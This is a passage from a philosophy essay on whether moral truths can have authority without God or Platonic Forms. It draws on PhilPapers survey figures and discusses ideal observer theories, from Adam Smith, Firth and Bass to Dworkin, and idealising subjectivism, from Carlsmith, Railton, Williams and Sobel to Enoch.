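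One reader commented under *The Moral Void* that he would defer to the tablet and conclude that his intuition was wrong. He added that if he could write his own tablet to suit his intuitions, so could a psychopath. This is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's suggestion, since Nora's tablet would have plenty about her friends and her work and nothing about strangers. Still, few people would start hurting children because of what they read on a tablet, which suggests that they are surer that pain is bad than of any theory about where moral truths come from.

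A realist can also deny that people could be wrong about everything. Yudkowsky's *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008) borrows an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Someone who believes that "beavers" are pure white, live in deserts and weigh 300 pounds has no beliefs about beavers. Yudkowsky argues that a standard that no human could recognise as moral, or come to accept through any argument, would similarly not be morality, but only a tablet with "Thou shalt murder" written on it. If he is right, some beliefs, perhaps including the belief that pain is bad, help determine what "morality" refers to. A commenter replied that human intuitions are just as arbitrary as the tablet, because people discover them in their DNA rather than choose them. But Yudkowsky's point is about what "morality" means, and a word can have a definite meaning even if people came to use it by accident.

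Realists who accept this have to limit how far the moral truth could lie beyond human understanding, but they can still deny that every individual would recognise it. In the dialogue, Subhan imagines Space Cannibals, aliens who keep their promises but kill for fun. No fact or argument could persuade them that murder is wrong. When asked where their mistake is, Obert can only guess that they have a bad axiom. Nora's sister has to say something similar about Nora, though Nora is much less alarming.

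Nora might agree that her indifference is morally bad and still ask why she should listen to morality. Parfit and Scanlon have the best answer. They think the relevant truths are about reasons, so if Nora has a reason to help, she cannot sensibly ask for a reason to heed it, because she would be asking for something she already has. For Railton, the question does make sense, and the answer depends on what Nora would want. A robust non-naturalist who says only that the man's pain is bad has to add that its badness gives everyone a reason.

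The tablet example shows that a standard gets no authority merely from being independent of people, though it does not refute any of these views. If the man's pain gives Nora a reason to help him, it does so because of what the pain is like, and a tablet could at most record this. Parfit and Scanlon can therefore reject step 1 of the argument, because the sister needs only a reason, not an authority.

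### How many atheists are moral realists

According to step 2, God and the Forms are the only candidates for the authority that the sister needs. Many philosophers evidently disagree. The 2020 PhilPapers survey had 1,785 respondents, and the percentages below leave out those who skipped a question or did not know enough about it.

| Question | Accepted or leaned towards | Share | Number who answered |
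|---|---|---|---|
| God | Atheism | 66.95% | 1,770 |
| God | Theism | 18.93% | 1,770 |
| Metaethics | Moral realism | 62.07% | 1,719 |
| Metaethics | Moral anti-realism | 26.12% | 1,719 |
| Abstract objects | Platonism | 38.38% | 1,639 |
| Abstract objects | Nominalism | 41.85% | 1,639 |

The shares of atheists and moral realists add up to 129.02%, so at least 29.02% of respondents must be both. This assumes that the same people answered both questions, which is nearly but not exactly true. Counting people avoids this assumption. About 1,185 of the 1,785 respondents favoured atheism and 1,067 favoured moral realism, so at least 467, or about 26%, favoured both.

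The real figure is probably higher. Carini reports that 59% of the atheist philosophers in the survey are moral realists, though he does not show how he got this number. If he is right, about 40% of the respondents are both atheists and moral realists.

Some of these atheists might believe in Platonic Forms. But theists and Platonists together make up at most 57.31% of the respondents, even if no one is both. Since 62.07% are moral realists, at least 4.76% are moral realists who favour neither theism nor Platonism, again assuming that the same people answered all the questions. This minimum probably leaves out many people who reject step 2, because the survey uses "Platonism" to mean belief in abstract objects in general. A philosopher who believes in numbers counts as a Platonist even if she thinks Plato was wrong about the Good.

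A separate question about more specific views of morality had 1,024 respondents. Naturalist realism was the most popular view, with 31.64%, ahead of non-naturalism with 26.56%. Many naturalists do not think that moral facts give everyone a reason to act, so the survey measured how many atheists believe in moral facts but not how many would side with Nora's sister.

A survey cannot show that step 2 is false either, since most philosophers could be wrong about what there is. But at least a quarter of the respondents favour both atheism and moral realism, so someone who uses step 2 cannot assume that others accept it. She has to argue against the moral facts that Enoch, Scanlon and Foot describe, not just against God or Plato's Form of the Good.

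## Approval from an ideal observer who does not exist

If there is no God and no Form of the Good, Nora's sister can still appeal to a hypothetical judge. She can say that Nora ought to care about strangers because anyone who knew all the facts and had no stake in the matter would want her to. This is an ideal observer theory. Kawall (2013) explains in *Ideal Observer Theories* that philosophers choose the observer's traits by identifying common faults in real people's judgments, such as false beliefs, inconsistency and bias in their own favour, and imagining someone without them.

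Courts already use an imaginary person in a similar way. A driver is negligent if a reasonable person in his place would have slowed down, and a court can rely on a true statement about what such a person would have done even if no such person exists. Similarly, the rules of chess and the position of the pieces can determine that White would win with perfect play, even if nobody has ever played perfectly from that position. Ideal observer theorists hope that the facts of a case and the observer's character likewise determine how the observer would react.

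The comparison with the law is limited. The reasonable person standard matters to drivers partly because real courts hold careless drivers liable, but no court enforces the ideal observer's judgments. There are also true statements about how any other imaginary judge would react, including a fully informed sadist who would be delighted by the stranger's broken wrist. The sister has to explain why the ideal observer's reactions bear on what Nora ought to do and the sadist's do not.

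### Adam Smith's impartial spectator

The Scottish philosopher and economist Adam Smith started from how people actually judge one another. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, reconstructs Smith's account from *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). When a woman sees a man lose his temper, she imagines being in his situation. If she thinks she would be about as angry, she approves of his anger, and otherwise she disapproves. People also learn to see themselves through the eyes of others who judge them this way.

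People soon find that real spectators are often misinformed or have something to gain. Adam Smith thought this bothers them because they want to deserve praise as well as get it. Ben-Moshe gives the example of a child whose mother praises him for a drawing that his brother made. He may enjoy the praise at first, but it will probably stop satisfying him because she is wrong about who drew it. Later he may also discount her praise of his own drawings, because she is his mother, and look for someone with no reason to flatter him.

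If no suitable judge is available, people can imagine an impartial spectator, a well-informed person with no connection to anyone involved. Adam Smith identified this spectator with conscience. He thought that when two people's interests conflict, each should look at those interests "with the eyes of a third person". Mueller (2016) adds that people need an imagined spectator even when they have real impartial ones, because the real spectators may disagree.

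If people imagine a spectator by drawing on their neighbours' reactions, the spectator may share their neighbours' prejudices. Adam Smith accepted some local variation, noting that manners Russians thought very polite would have seemed barbarous at the French court. But he condemned the ancient Greeks for killing unwanted infants, although their customs allowed it. Ben-Moshe therefore suggests that the spectator develops in two stages. A slaveholder may at first be impartial only between slaveholders. If he learns more about the people he has enslaved and imagines what their lives are like for them, he may see that he has no basis for leaving them out.

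Ben-Moshe's example is John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. In 1788 Newton answered the claim that Africans were savages by recalling that he had often slept safely in their towns, in a house full of trade goods with only a mat for a door. Newton had also become a Christian, so information and sympathy alone may not have changed his mind.

Scholars disagree about how ideal Adam Smith's spectator is. *Sentiments and Spectators* (2014) holds the philosopher Roderick Firth largely responsible for the view that the spectator is an ideal observer. *Adam Smith's impartial spectator* argues that the spectator is a normal person who has learned which emotional responses are proper, since an all-knowing judge would not fit Smith's aim of explaining morality in terms of human nature.

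### Firth's six conditions

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Firth proposed a definition of "wrong" without explaining how people come to imagine a spectator. On his definition, to call something wrong is to say that *any* ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, which we can think of as disapproval. He gave the observer six characteristics.

| Condition | What the observer is like | What the condition rules out |
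|---|---|---|
| Omniscient about non-moral facts | Knows everything except what is right and wrong | Mistakes due to ignorance |
| Omnipercipient | Vividly imagines how things feel to everyone affected | Knowing that something hurts without appreciating how much |
| Disinterested | Has no personal interests that could distort the judgement | Favouring oneself or one's friends |
| Dispassionate | Is free of distorting passions such as vengefulness | Condemning someone in anger |
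| Consistent | Reacts in the same way to relevantly similar cases | Making unexplained exceptions |
| Otherwise normal | Resembles an ordinary human being in other respects | Reactions too alien to have any bearing on human life |

The first condition leaves out moral facts because the definition would otherwise be circular. Bass explains in *Divine Command Theory without a Divine Commander* why the observer has to know *all* the other facts, not just the relevant ones. Deciding which facts are morally relevant is already a moral judgement, so Firth could not use relevance to decide what the observer needs to know. Firth remarked that the description closely matches God, if God is thought of as an infallible moral judge.

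Firth's definition explains genuine moral disagreement better than the simpler view that "wrong" means "I disapprove of it". If Nora and her sister were only reporting their own feelings, both could be right, but if they are both talking about how any ideal observer would react, they contradict each other. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the theory on the ground that it can explain such disagreement.

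Nora has the knowledge, imagination and consistency of an ideal observer, but she is not disinterested, because she is attached to her friends and her work. Removing these attachments might leave her indifferent to everyone, strangers included, and that would be perfectly impartial. Only the last condition seems to exclude an indifferent observer, since most people who vividly imagine a stranger's pain want it to stop. According to Bass, Charles Taliaferro excluded indifference more directly by adding that the observer is loving. But a critic can then ask why the description should include love.

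Ben-Moshe thinks Firth's observer is too remote from human beings. Ordinary people cannot easily tell how an all-knowing being would react, and it is unclear why its reactions should bind them. Bass interprets the omniscience requirement more modestly, as a reminder that there may be relevant facts nobody has noticed yet. This reading makes the theory easier to use but does not explain why the observer's reactions are binding.

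### What the approval is supposed to do

How much the observer could help Nora's sister depends on whether the observer's approval is evidence of value, defines a word, or makes things valuable.

A realist can treat the observer's approval as evidence, since someone who is well informed and unbiased may be good at detecting moral facts that don't depend on that approval. This explains well why the observer should have these traits. But then a moral fact makes it true that Nora ought to care, and the observer only helps people find out about it.

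Firth wanted to analyse what moral words mean. If his definition is correct and any ideal observer would disapprove of Nora's indifference, then the sister is correct when she calls it wrong. But a definition alone gives nobody a reason to act. A wine club might define a "noble" wine as one that its late founder would have enjoyed. A visitor could learn to use the word correctly and still have no reason to order noble wines.

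Approval might instead be what makes things right or good. Richard Brandt, another American philosopher, used the observer mainly to provide a standard for correct moral judgements, and Ben-Moshe does the same. On Ben-Moshe's view, cruelty is wrong because a suitable spectator would disapprove of it. Only this use of approval makes the observer a rival to God and the Forms in step 2 of the argument. Since the observer does not exist, the wrongness has to depend on a fact about how the observer *would* react. Such facts are not mysterious in themselves, since a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. But the glass's fragility has a basis in its structure, and an observer theorist has to say what the corresponding basis is for facts about the observer's reactions.

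### Why Bass thinks a real commander adds nothing

Bass argues that defenders of divine command theory already rely mostly on the ideal observer. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that they can answer the Euthyphro dilemma by counting only the commands of a loving God. His argument then goes roughly as follows.

1. If only a loving God's commands create obligations, the theory can avoid making cruelty obligatory.
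2. This works only if there are facts about what a loving God would or could command that do not depend on God's will.
3. These are also facts about what any being would or could command who was all-knowing, vividly aware of how others feel, impartial and loving.
4. Such facts can hold whether or not a being of this kind exists.
5. So wrongness could be the property of being contrary to what such a being *would* command.
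6. This theory forbids the same acts as divine command theory and makes wrongness just as independent of human opinion, without assuming that God exists.
7. Other things being equal, the simpler theory is better.

Bass supports step 2 by asking whether God could change what is good. If God could make malice good tomorrow, his goodness would not rule out malicious commands. If he cannot, some truths about goodness are necessary and would hold even if there were no God.

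The qualification in step 7 matters because someone who already believes in God for other reasons does not simplify her theory by leaving God out of ethics. A philosopher can also use both theories. On Kawall's description, Thomas Carson appealed to the preferences of a suitable God if one exists, and otherwise to those of an ideal observer.

Bass's observer issues commands because approval comes in degrees. Suppose actions score from 0 to 100 and people must choose actions that score at least 75. Dropping from 75 to 74 is forbidden, while the much larger drop from 100 to 75 is not. It is hard to see how value alone could explain this, but a command can set the minimum at 75.

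The argument is weakest where it moves from what a loving being *could* command to what it *would* command. To answer the Euthyphro dilemma, Robert Adams needs only limits on what a loving God could command. He thinks a loving God might have commanded different things within those limits. So there might be a fact about what God has commanded on euthanasia, for example, but no fact about what an ideal observer would command.

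Bass replies by supposing that a total ban on euthanasia and a partial ban would be equally good. If people don't need a single rule, the observer need not choose one, just as nobody needs a command telling them which honest occupation to choose. If they do need a single rule, perhaps to avoid confusion, the observer would want them to pick one, for example by majority vote. The same reply works for Morton's example of how much people must give to charity, because people can make an arbitrary choice as well as God can.

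### Whether somebody has to make the demand

Adams can also object that an obligation requires an actual demand, which an imaginary observer cannot make. The objection favours God over the observer only if some of our obligations do not come from any human demand.

Bass doubts that anyone can give a clear example of such an obligation. Babies and future generations cannot demand anything of us now, but other people can do so on their behalf. If an obligation is clear enough to serve as an example, we already agree that people have it, so we can make the demand ourselves.

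This reply is less convincing when a whole society is wrong. In an isolated society where even the slaves have come to accept slavery, the slaveholders still ought to free their slaves, but nobody is demanding it. Bass suggests that a demand could come from all of us insofar as we are well informed and rational. If it is enough that people *would* make this demand, then obligations do not require actual demands, and Adams loses his objection to the ideal observer. Otherwise, Bass has not found a human source for this obligation.

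A believer may say instead that every obligation is owed to someone, and that nobody can owe obedience to a person who does not exist. Bass agrees that nobody owes gratitude to an imaginary benefactor. But he points out that different obligations can be owed to different people, just as every child has a mother although no one woman is the mother of every child. Someone who makes a promise owes it to the person she promised, and Nora may owe help to the man in the road, who is real and may well be asking for it. The observer only has to determine which claims are valid, since some demands, such as a robber's, are not.

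Nora can then ask why the observer's view of the man's claim should count for more than her own. A deity's view would not count for more than hers just because the deity was a real person, although a believer may think it an advantage that God is real and that Nora could have a relationship with him. Asura, the hateful deity in Thibodeau's example, would also be a real person if he existed, and his view would not count for more than hers. If God's view does, this must be at least partly because of God's character, which Bass's observer shares.

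### Dworkin's hypothetical contract

Political philosophers have had a similar debate about hypothetical agreements. John Rawls proposed testing principles of justice by asking what people would agree to if they did not know their own talents and tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* entry contrasts this with earlier accounts such as Adam Smith's, which rely on one person's impartial judgement instead of an agreement among many.

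In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objects that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He imagines a poker game in which the players discover mid-hand that a card is missing. One player wants to abandon the hand, but another refuses because he is about to win. The second player would have agreed to abandon such hands if anyone had raised the question before the game, but he never actually agreed, so he has not broken an agreement. The real argument against him is that abandoning the hand is fair, and what he would have agreed to adds nothing to that argument.

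Sometimes the fact that a person would have accepted a deal does not even suggest a good argument for holding them to it. Dworkin imagines that on Monday he would have sold a painting for $100 because he did not know its value. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. Nobody can fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Dworkin did not reject hypothetical reasoning altogether, and Clayton (2015) notes in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning* that Dworkin used it in his own theory of justice. Dworkin also allowed that a doctor may give a transfusion to an unconscious man who would have consented. There, the hypothetical consent shows what the man's own will was like at the time, whereas an ideal observer's approval does not show what Nora's own will is like.

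Stark (2000) argues in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* that Dworkin's point does not apply to moral theories. If a stranger weeds her garden without asking, he cannot make her pay $25 by pointing out that she would have agreed to that price. Actual consent matters here because it allows the gardener to enforce the bargain. But nobody thinks the duty not to harm others binds only people who have agreed to it, so a theory of why harming people is wrong does not need to rely on actual consent.

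Stark's argument applies even more clearly to approval. A patient's consent changes what a surgeon may do, but only if the patient actually gives it. Approval normally has no such effect. If an ideal observer existed and approved of Nora's helping the man, his approval would not oblige her to help any more than a wise neighbour's would. So the observer's nonexistence does not deprive the theory of an act that would have created an obligation.

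But commands are more like consent, since an order doesn't exist until someone gives it. Replacing approval with commands lets Bass distinguish sharply between what people must do and what would merely be good, but it makes his theory more vulnerable to Dworkin's objection. He could instead say that the observer would approve of a rule requiring people to help. That would also make the distinction, but the rule would need some other source of authority.

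Dworkin's claim that the hypothetical agreement adds nothing is harder to answer. If an observer would disapprove of cruelty because of what it does to its victims, then the real argument against cruelty may be the harm to the victims. Stark replies on Rawls's behalf that this gets his theory backwards. Rawls thought that principles are just because people would choose them in the fair situation he imagined, not that people would choose them because they are already just. Similarly, the winner of a fair lottery is entitled to the prize because of the draw, not because she deserved it beforehand.

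But a lottery has no winner until somebody holds the draw. Stark notes that, for Rawls, a procedure of this kind must actually be carried out, so the imagined choice only represents such a procedure. An imaginary procedure has a definite result only if something determines how it would turn out. For an ideal observer, that would have to be the observer's character and the facts of the case. If two observers could meet all of Firth's conditions and still react differently to the same case, the conditions do not determine the result.

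### Two observers and a dying thief

Walter is 81 and dying in prison. He has served three years of a ten-year sentence for stealing the savings of forty neighbours. The parole board must decide whether to release him. He will never steal again, and releasing him would not encourage other thieves.

Ada and Bruno are ideal observers who know every non-moral fact. They vividly imagine Walter's fear of dying in a cell and what his neighbours felt when they found their savings gone. Neither is angry or has any connection with Walter or his victims. Ada has a gentle temperament and cares more about mercy than about giving people what they deserve, while Bruno is sterner and cares more about desert. Both are consistent and have normal temperaments. Ada approves of releasing Walter, and Bruno disapproves.

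If two such observers are possible, not every ideal observer would approve of releasing Walter, and not every one would disapprove, so by Firth's definition his release is neither right nor wrong. Keeping him in prison is not wrong either, since Bruno approves of it. Oddly, if Ada accepts Firth's definition, she must conclude that keeping Walter in prison is not wrong, although she disapproves of it with full knowledge and without bias. She knows all the non-moral facts, so she knows how Bruno reacts.

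Brandt and Carson both objected to Firth that ideal observers might disagree. Their objection holds even if no two ideal observers ever have. *ideal disagreement* (2010) argues that possible disagreement between ideal judges matters just as much as actual disagreement, unlike with thermometers. If two real thermometers give different readings, one of them is probably faulty, but merely imagining a different reading is no reason to doubt a thermometer. The post's claim seems right about Firth's theory, which is about what any possible ideal observer would do.

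A defender can accept some relativism. Ben-Moshe quotes Carson's suggestion that if ideal observers agree about only some moral questions, only those questions have objectively correct answers. On the other questions, an act might be right relative to observers like Ada and wrong relative to observers like Bruno. This is a reasonable view of Walter's case, since many people find such cases hard.

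Appealing to an ideal observer becomes riskier for Nora's sister if each person's standard comes from observers who share that person's temperament. An observer with a temperament like Nora's might not care about strangers either. The sister therefore has to limit which temperaments count as normal, and Nora can ask why her own is excluded.

Other defenders expect ideal observers to converge. They may say that Bruno would want to release Walter if he really appreciated Walter's fear. But Bruno appreciates that fear as vividly as Ada does, and she appreciates the victims' losses as vividly as he does. Perhaps a being who fully appreciated both could react in only one way, but we can't test this. Among ordinary people, more information often settles disputes about what will happen, but it is less clear that it settles disputes about how much mercy should count against desert.

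A defender could also change the conditions. Taliaferro, who defended the theory against Carson in *The Environmental Ethics of the Ideal Observer* (1988), favoured a loving observer. Such an observer would love Walter's victims as well as Walter, so love might not favour releasing him. The defender could add more conditions, such as a requirement to put mercy first, until all the remaining observers agreed, but then she would have decided the case herself by choosing the conditions.

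Ideal observers may not need to agree on everything to settle Nora's case. The man in the road has done nothing to deserve a broken wrist, and helping him would take Nora little effort. Ada and Bruno would both want her to help, and both would condemn slavery and torture for fun. Ben-Moshe holds that a universal impartial spectator rules out slavery and genocide but leaves room for local differences in manners and virtues. So hard cases like Walter's do not show that the sister is wrong, as long as she can exclude observers who are indifferent to everyone.

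### Why these observers and not others

The sister still faces a version of the Euthyphro dilemma. If ideal observers disapprove of cruelty because it is wrong, their disapproval is only evidence that it is wrong. If cruelty is wrong because they disapprove of it, it seems cruelty would have been fine if they had approved.

A defender can answer that ideal observers could not like cruelty, just as Adams answers that a loving God could not command it. In one respect her answer is easier to defend than his, because an imaginary judge has whatever character the definition gives him and so cannot turn out to be cruel. But someone could just as easily define a sadistic observer who is fully informed and consistent and takes equal pleasure in everyone's pain. What the sadist would approve of is as much a fact as what Ada would approve of.

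If the defender chooses Ada because kindness is better than cruelty, she relies on a standard of goodness that the observers' approval does not explain. Bass accepts this. Like Adams, he offers only a theory of obligation, and he points out that believers also rely on plausible claims about what is good without proving them. This is a fair reply to believers, but it is less useful against someone who thinks that nothing has value unless an authority gives it value, because Bass's theory assumes that love is already good.

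The defender may also say that observers disapprove of cruelty because of the pain it causes, not because they first notice that it is wrong, so their disapproval is not arbitrary. But Thibodeau's question about God's reasons applies here too. If the pain is a good reason for the observer to disapprove, it seems to be a good reason for Nora to help, and the observer is unnecessary. To keep the observer, the defender has to say that pain counts against an act only because an ideal observer would respond to it with disapproval, and then she can't say that the observer is responding to a reason that was already there.

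Ben-Moshe defends the choice of observer by appealing to how people already judge. We distrust judges who do not know the facts or who have a personal stake, so we have a reason to imagine a judge without these faults. David Enoch, who wrote *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* in reply to a critic, has argued that theories like this cannot justify privileging idealised responses over actual ones. Ben-Moshe admits that his account assumes a connection between morality and impartiality, but he thinks the assumption is modest because even a slaveholder expects a judge to be impartial between slaveholders.

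This explains why an impartial observer is a good model of *moral* judgement, but Nora may not care about being moral. Ben-Moshe answers that people are motivated by a desire to deserve approval, which only an impartial spectator can fully satisfy. He allows that some people may lack this desire, though he doubts there are many, and says we might not know how to apply moral standards to them. Nora may well want to deserve her friends' approval, but after full reflection she still does not mind whether an impartial stranger would approve of her. She can agree that any ideal observer would want her to cross the road and still ask why that observer should decide what she values when her own fully informed judgement is different.

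## Values a person would hold on reflection

Nora might take more notice of a hypothetical judge if the judge were a version of herself. Idealising subjectivists appeal to such a judge. They do not have to say which temperaments count as normal, because each person starts with her own. They can also explain why the judge's verdict concerns Nora, since the judge is Nora, but better informed and less confused.

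The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is drawn to the view but troubled by its difficulties, defines it as the claim that something is intrinsically valuable relative to an agent if and only if, *and because*, she would have certain attitudes towards it after an idealisation procedure. "Intrinsically" means for its own sake, and "relative to an agent" means that the thing gives her a reason to act but may give other people none. The attitudes could be desires, judgements, commitments or plans, depending on the version.

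This subjectivist view differs from Plato's in holding that things are valuable because a person's informed self would value them. If anyone who knew everything would see the Form of the Good and love it, then each person's informed self would value exactly the good things, but only because they were good already. Subjectivists can also allow that all idealised people would agree, as long as this agreement makes things valuable and does not just reveal that they are. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, writes that the right sort of desire grounds what is good for a person and does not merely track it.

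### From present attitudes to reflective values

The procedure starts with a person's present attitudes, which are usually inconsistent. Nora's brother wants a drink every evening, but he also wants to be a good father, despises his own father for drinking, and believes that his daughter does not notice.

Next, we imagine that he is informed and vividly understands what the information means. He learns what whisky is doing to his liver and that his daughter lies awake listening for him on the stairs, and he imagines those nights as she experiences them. Then we imagine him removing inconsistencies. He condemns his father for something he excuses in himself, and he cannot find a difference between the two cases. If he ends up caring much more about being sober than about drinking, sobriety is one of his reflective values, and a subjectivist concludes that it is already valuable relative to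 him, even though he still drinks.

Nobody has to carry out this procedure. It is enough that the brother *would* value sobriety if he went through it, and his present psychology could make this true, much as a glass's structure makes it fragile. But this is only a prediction about what he would value, and a psychologist could accept it without thinking that the brother ought to do anything. The subjectivist also claims that the values he would reach have authority over him.

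### Lewis, Railton and Williams

David Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is a value if we would desire to desire it after imagining it as fully as possible. The brother wants whisky but may wish he didn't, and on Lewis's view the wish is a better guide to what he values than the craving. Sobel notes that Lewis required accurate imagination but not knowledge of every fact. Lewis also wrote about what *we* would value, so on his account Nora's case depends partly on whether "we" includes people who differ from her.

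According to Sobel, Michael Smith has objected that someone with Lewis's general approach has no good reason to favor a desire about desires over whichever desire is stronger. Carlsmith raises the same problem using the example of Harriet, who wants her co-worker to fail and suffer but wishes she did not want this. Most of us hope the wish prevails, but if both are just desires, it is unclear why the one about the other should take priority.

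Peter Railton asked what a better-informed self would want for the actual self. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. The informed Lonnie may not be thirsty himself, so Railton considers his wishes for the actual Lonnie rather than his own desire to drink.

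*Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (Jurjako, 2026) uses an example from Michael Smith to show why it matters whether a person copies a perfectly rational version of himself or takes its advice. A man loses a squash match so badly that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. A perfectly rational version of him would walk over and shake hands. If the actual man did the same, he might get close enough to his opponent to lose control. A rational adviser who knew how angry he was would tell him to leave the court.

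Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if she could reach the motivation to do it by sound deliberation from motives she already has. In his best-known example, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes the glass in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. He has no reason to drink it, because correcting his mistake would remove his desire to. Williams required only the correction of false beliefs, not full information. He also thought deliberation could do more than find means to fixed ends, because it includes imagination, which can create new desires and destroy old ones.

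The brother may have a reason to stop drinking on all three accounts. On Williams's account, this is because thinking about his daughter, whom he already loves, could lead him to want to stop. Nora, however, has no motive that would lead her, through sound deliberation, to care about strangers, so on Williams's account she has no reason to care about them. Railton's account agrees if her informed self would not want her to care about them.

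### Correcting means and changing ends

The petrol example makes idealisation look uncontroversial, and so does Carlsmith's example of Alfred. Alfred takes his new puppy, Doggo, to the park because he wants to make a puppy happy, but Doggo is really an unconscious robot. Learning this shows Alfred that he has chosen the wrong means, but it does not change what he wants.

Most of Carlsmith's other cases are different, because idealisation changes what the person cares about. Denny is about to buy a grand piano, though he knows that giving the $10,000 to a malaria charity instead would probably save several lives. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would want to donate. Betty is passionate about a cause and may be right about everything it achieves, but she would lose her enthusiasm if she learned that her passion came from wanting to impress a friend.

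Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. Suppose she has a ticket to Los Angeles and will pay $10 each time to exchange it for one she prefers. She exchanges it for a ticket to San Francisco, then New York, then Los Angeles, and ends up with the ticket she started with and $30 less. This shows her that her preferences have to change. But she could drop any one of the three, and her favourite city would be different in each case. Carlsmith says that on reflection she would put New York first. If so, something about Francene other than her $30 loss has to explain why.

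Carlsmith suspects that some of the view's appeal comes from people confusing it with correcting someone's choice of means. This seems likely. Nearly everyone, including people who think only actual desires matter, agrees that Alfred and the man with the petrol are making a mistake, but showing that Denny is making one takes a separate argument.

### A drowning child and an expensive suit

In another of Carlsmith's cases, Giovanni accepts three judgements:

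1. It is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
2. It is permissible to buy a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child.
3. There is no morally relevant difference between these two cases.

Suppose a person judges that a choice in one case is wrong, that a choice in another case is permissible, and that the two cases do not differ in any way that matters. These judgements are inconsistent, because if the cases do not differ in any way that matters, either both choices are wrong or both are permissible. To be consistent, the person has to give up at least one judgement, and giving up any one is enough.

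Suppose Giovanni first thinks about what would follow if buying the suit were wrong. Buying the next suit would be wrong too, and so would paying for his holiday and most of his other purchases, until he had little left to give. He is sure he is not acting wrongly every time he buys something he doesn't need, so he looks for a difference between the cases. He decides that people have a special duty to those they meet face to face, and he gives up judgement 3.

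Now suppose he starts again with the same three judgements, but thinks about the drowning child first. To test whether distance matters, he imagines that the pond is ten miles away and that he can drain it by pressing a button that will ruin his suit. It still seems wrong not to press it. To test whether it matters that other people could help, he imagines ten adults standing by the pond doing nothing. It still seems wrong to walk past. He finds no other difference that seems important, so he gives up judgement 2.

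| | First reflection | Second reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Letting the child drown is wrong | Keeps | Keeps |
| 2. Buying the suit is permissible | Keeps | Gives up |
| 3. The cases do not differ in a way that matters | Gives up | Keeps |
| How he sees donating afterwards | Generous but optional | Required, like rescuing the child |

In each reflection, Giovanni can also consider the arguments from the other. After the first, he can say that the button gives him direct control over one particular child's life, which an appeal from a charity does not. After the second, he can accept that morality is very demanding and that he will often fall short. He has all the facts both times and ends up with consistent views. The results differ because each time he gives different weight to a general principle and to his confidence about a particular case, and this may depend on which he considered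 first.

A realist can say that one of these reflections ended in a mistake, even if nobody can tell which. A subjectivist can say so only if one of them was less than ideal. Carlsmith stipulates that Giovanni would give up judgement 3 if he had to choose. If he would do so consistently, that settles which judgement he would drop. But if he would drop judgement 3 on most days and judgement 2 after reading about a famine, the subjectivist has to say which choice counts.

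Philosophers use the term "reflective equilibrium" for the end point of this kind of adjustment between principles and particular judgements. Carlsmith considers whether we could decide how to make the adjustments by borrowing standards that work in subjects with right answers. Simpler theories tend to do well in physics, for example, so perhaps Giovanni should prefer a simpler morality. Carlsmith doubts that this follows. Simplicity may be useful in physics because the truth there is often simple, but for a subjectivist there is no independent truth about Giovanni's values for a simple theory to match.

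### Enoch's watch

David Enoch thinks this difficulty affects the whole idea of idealising. In *Why idealize?* (2005), he considers someone who uses a watch to tell the time. It makes sense for her to change the battery, because the time does not depend on what her watch shows. If the watch determined the time, she would have no reason to change the battery, because "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading" (quoted by Sobel).

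This leaves subjectivists with a dilemma. If they consult idealised desires because these are better at detecting what is valuable, they are treating value as independent of desire. Consulting actual desires avoids this problem but implies that getting the petrol is good for the man who mistakenly wants it.

A subjectivist might reply that idealised desires give more plausible answers. Enoch objects that someone could invent many theories that give plausible answers, so a good theory needs further support. Lewis appealed to the fact that people already trust their desires more when they know what the options are like. Enoch accepts this, but thinks the best explanation is that people believe, perhaps falsely, that they are detecting values that were already there.

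Sobel answers that information does help people detect something independent of their desires, but what they detect is what the options are like, not how valuable they are. He compares it to finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester cleans the taster's palate between samples and varies the order, so that toothpaste does not spoil the first one. The tester does this without knowing the taster's favourite or thinking that there is a flavour she ought to like. Similarly, a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, wants the marriage as she imagines it. Sobel thinks a desire is more truly for its object if it would survive an accurate picture of that object. He borrows a phrase from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote of a person with "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual".

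Sobel also rejects Enoch's claim that subjectivists should start from actual desires. Subjectivists want a person's good not to seem alien to her. But people rarely find a good alien just because they did not know they would like it. Parents tell children to try new food because they might like it, and travellers ask locals where to eat.

This answers the watch example well, since it gives a subjectivist something independent to be accurate about. But it is less clear that it justifies changing people's ends. The taster presumably wanted a flavour she would enjoy all along, so the test may only show her how to get it. Sobel considers this objection. His main response is that Enoch cannot use it, because Enoch thinks even a theory that counts only a person's basic desires has to explain why it ignores the others. This may be a good reply to Enoch, but it does not help against someone who thinks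 basic desires are special.

Sobel's argument also supports only part of the usual procedure. Giovanni can know exactly what drowning is like and still not know which judgement to give up. Harriet may know exactly how her co-worker would suffer, and that suffering may be what she wants. A perfect forecast may also be impossible. Sobel argued in earlier work that someone who has experienced many first kisses can no longer find out what a first kiss would be like for a person who has never kissed anyone.

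*Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* is Enoch's reply to Sobel. In the original article, Enoch had already conceded that his objection does not apply to revisionary accounts, which accept that ordinary ideas about value may be confused and propose a replacement that keeps as much of them as possible. A revisionary subjectivist can agree that people look for more information because they think they are detecting independent values, but say that no such values exist and that the habit is still worth keeping. Sobel points out that Lewis, Railton, Williams and Richard Brandt all offered their theories in roughly this spirit, so Enoch's objection does not apply to many of the best-known subjectivist theories.

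### The exchange over Jurjako's book

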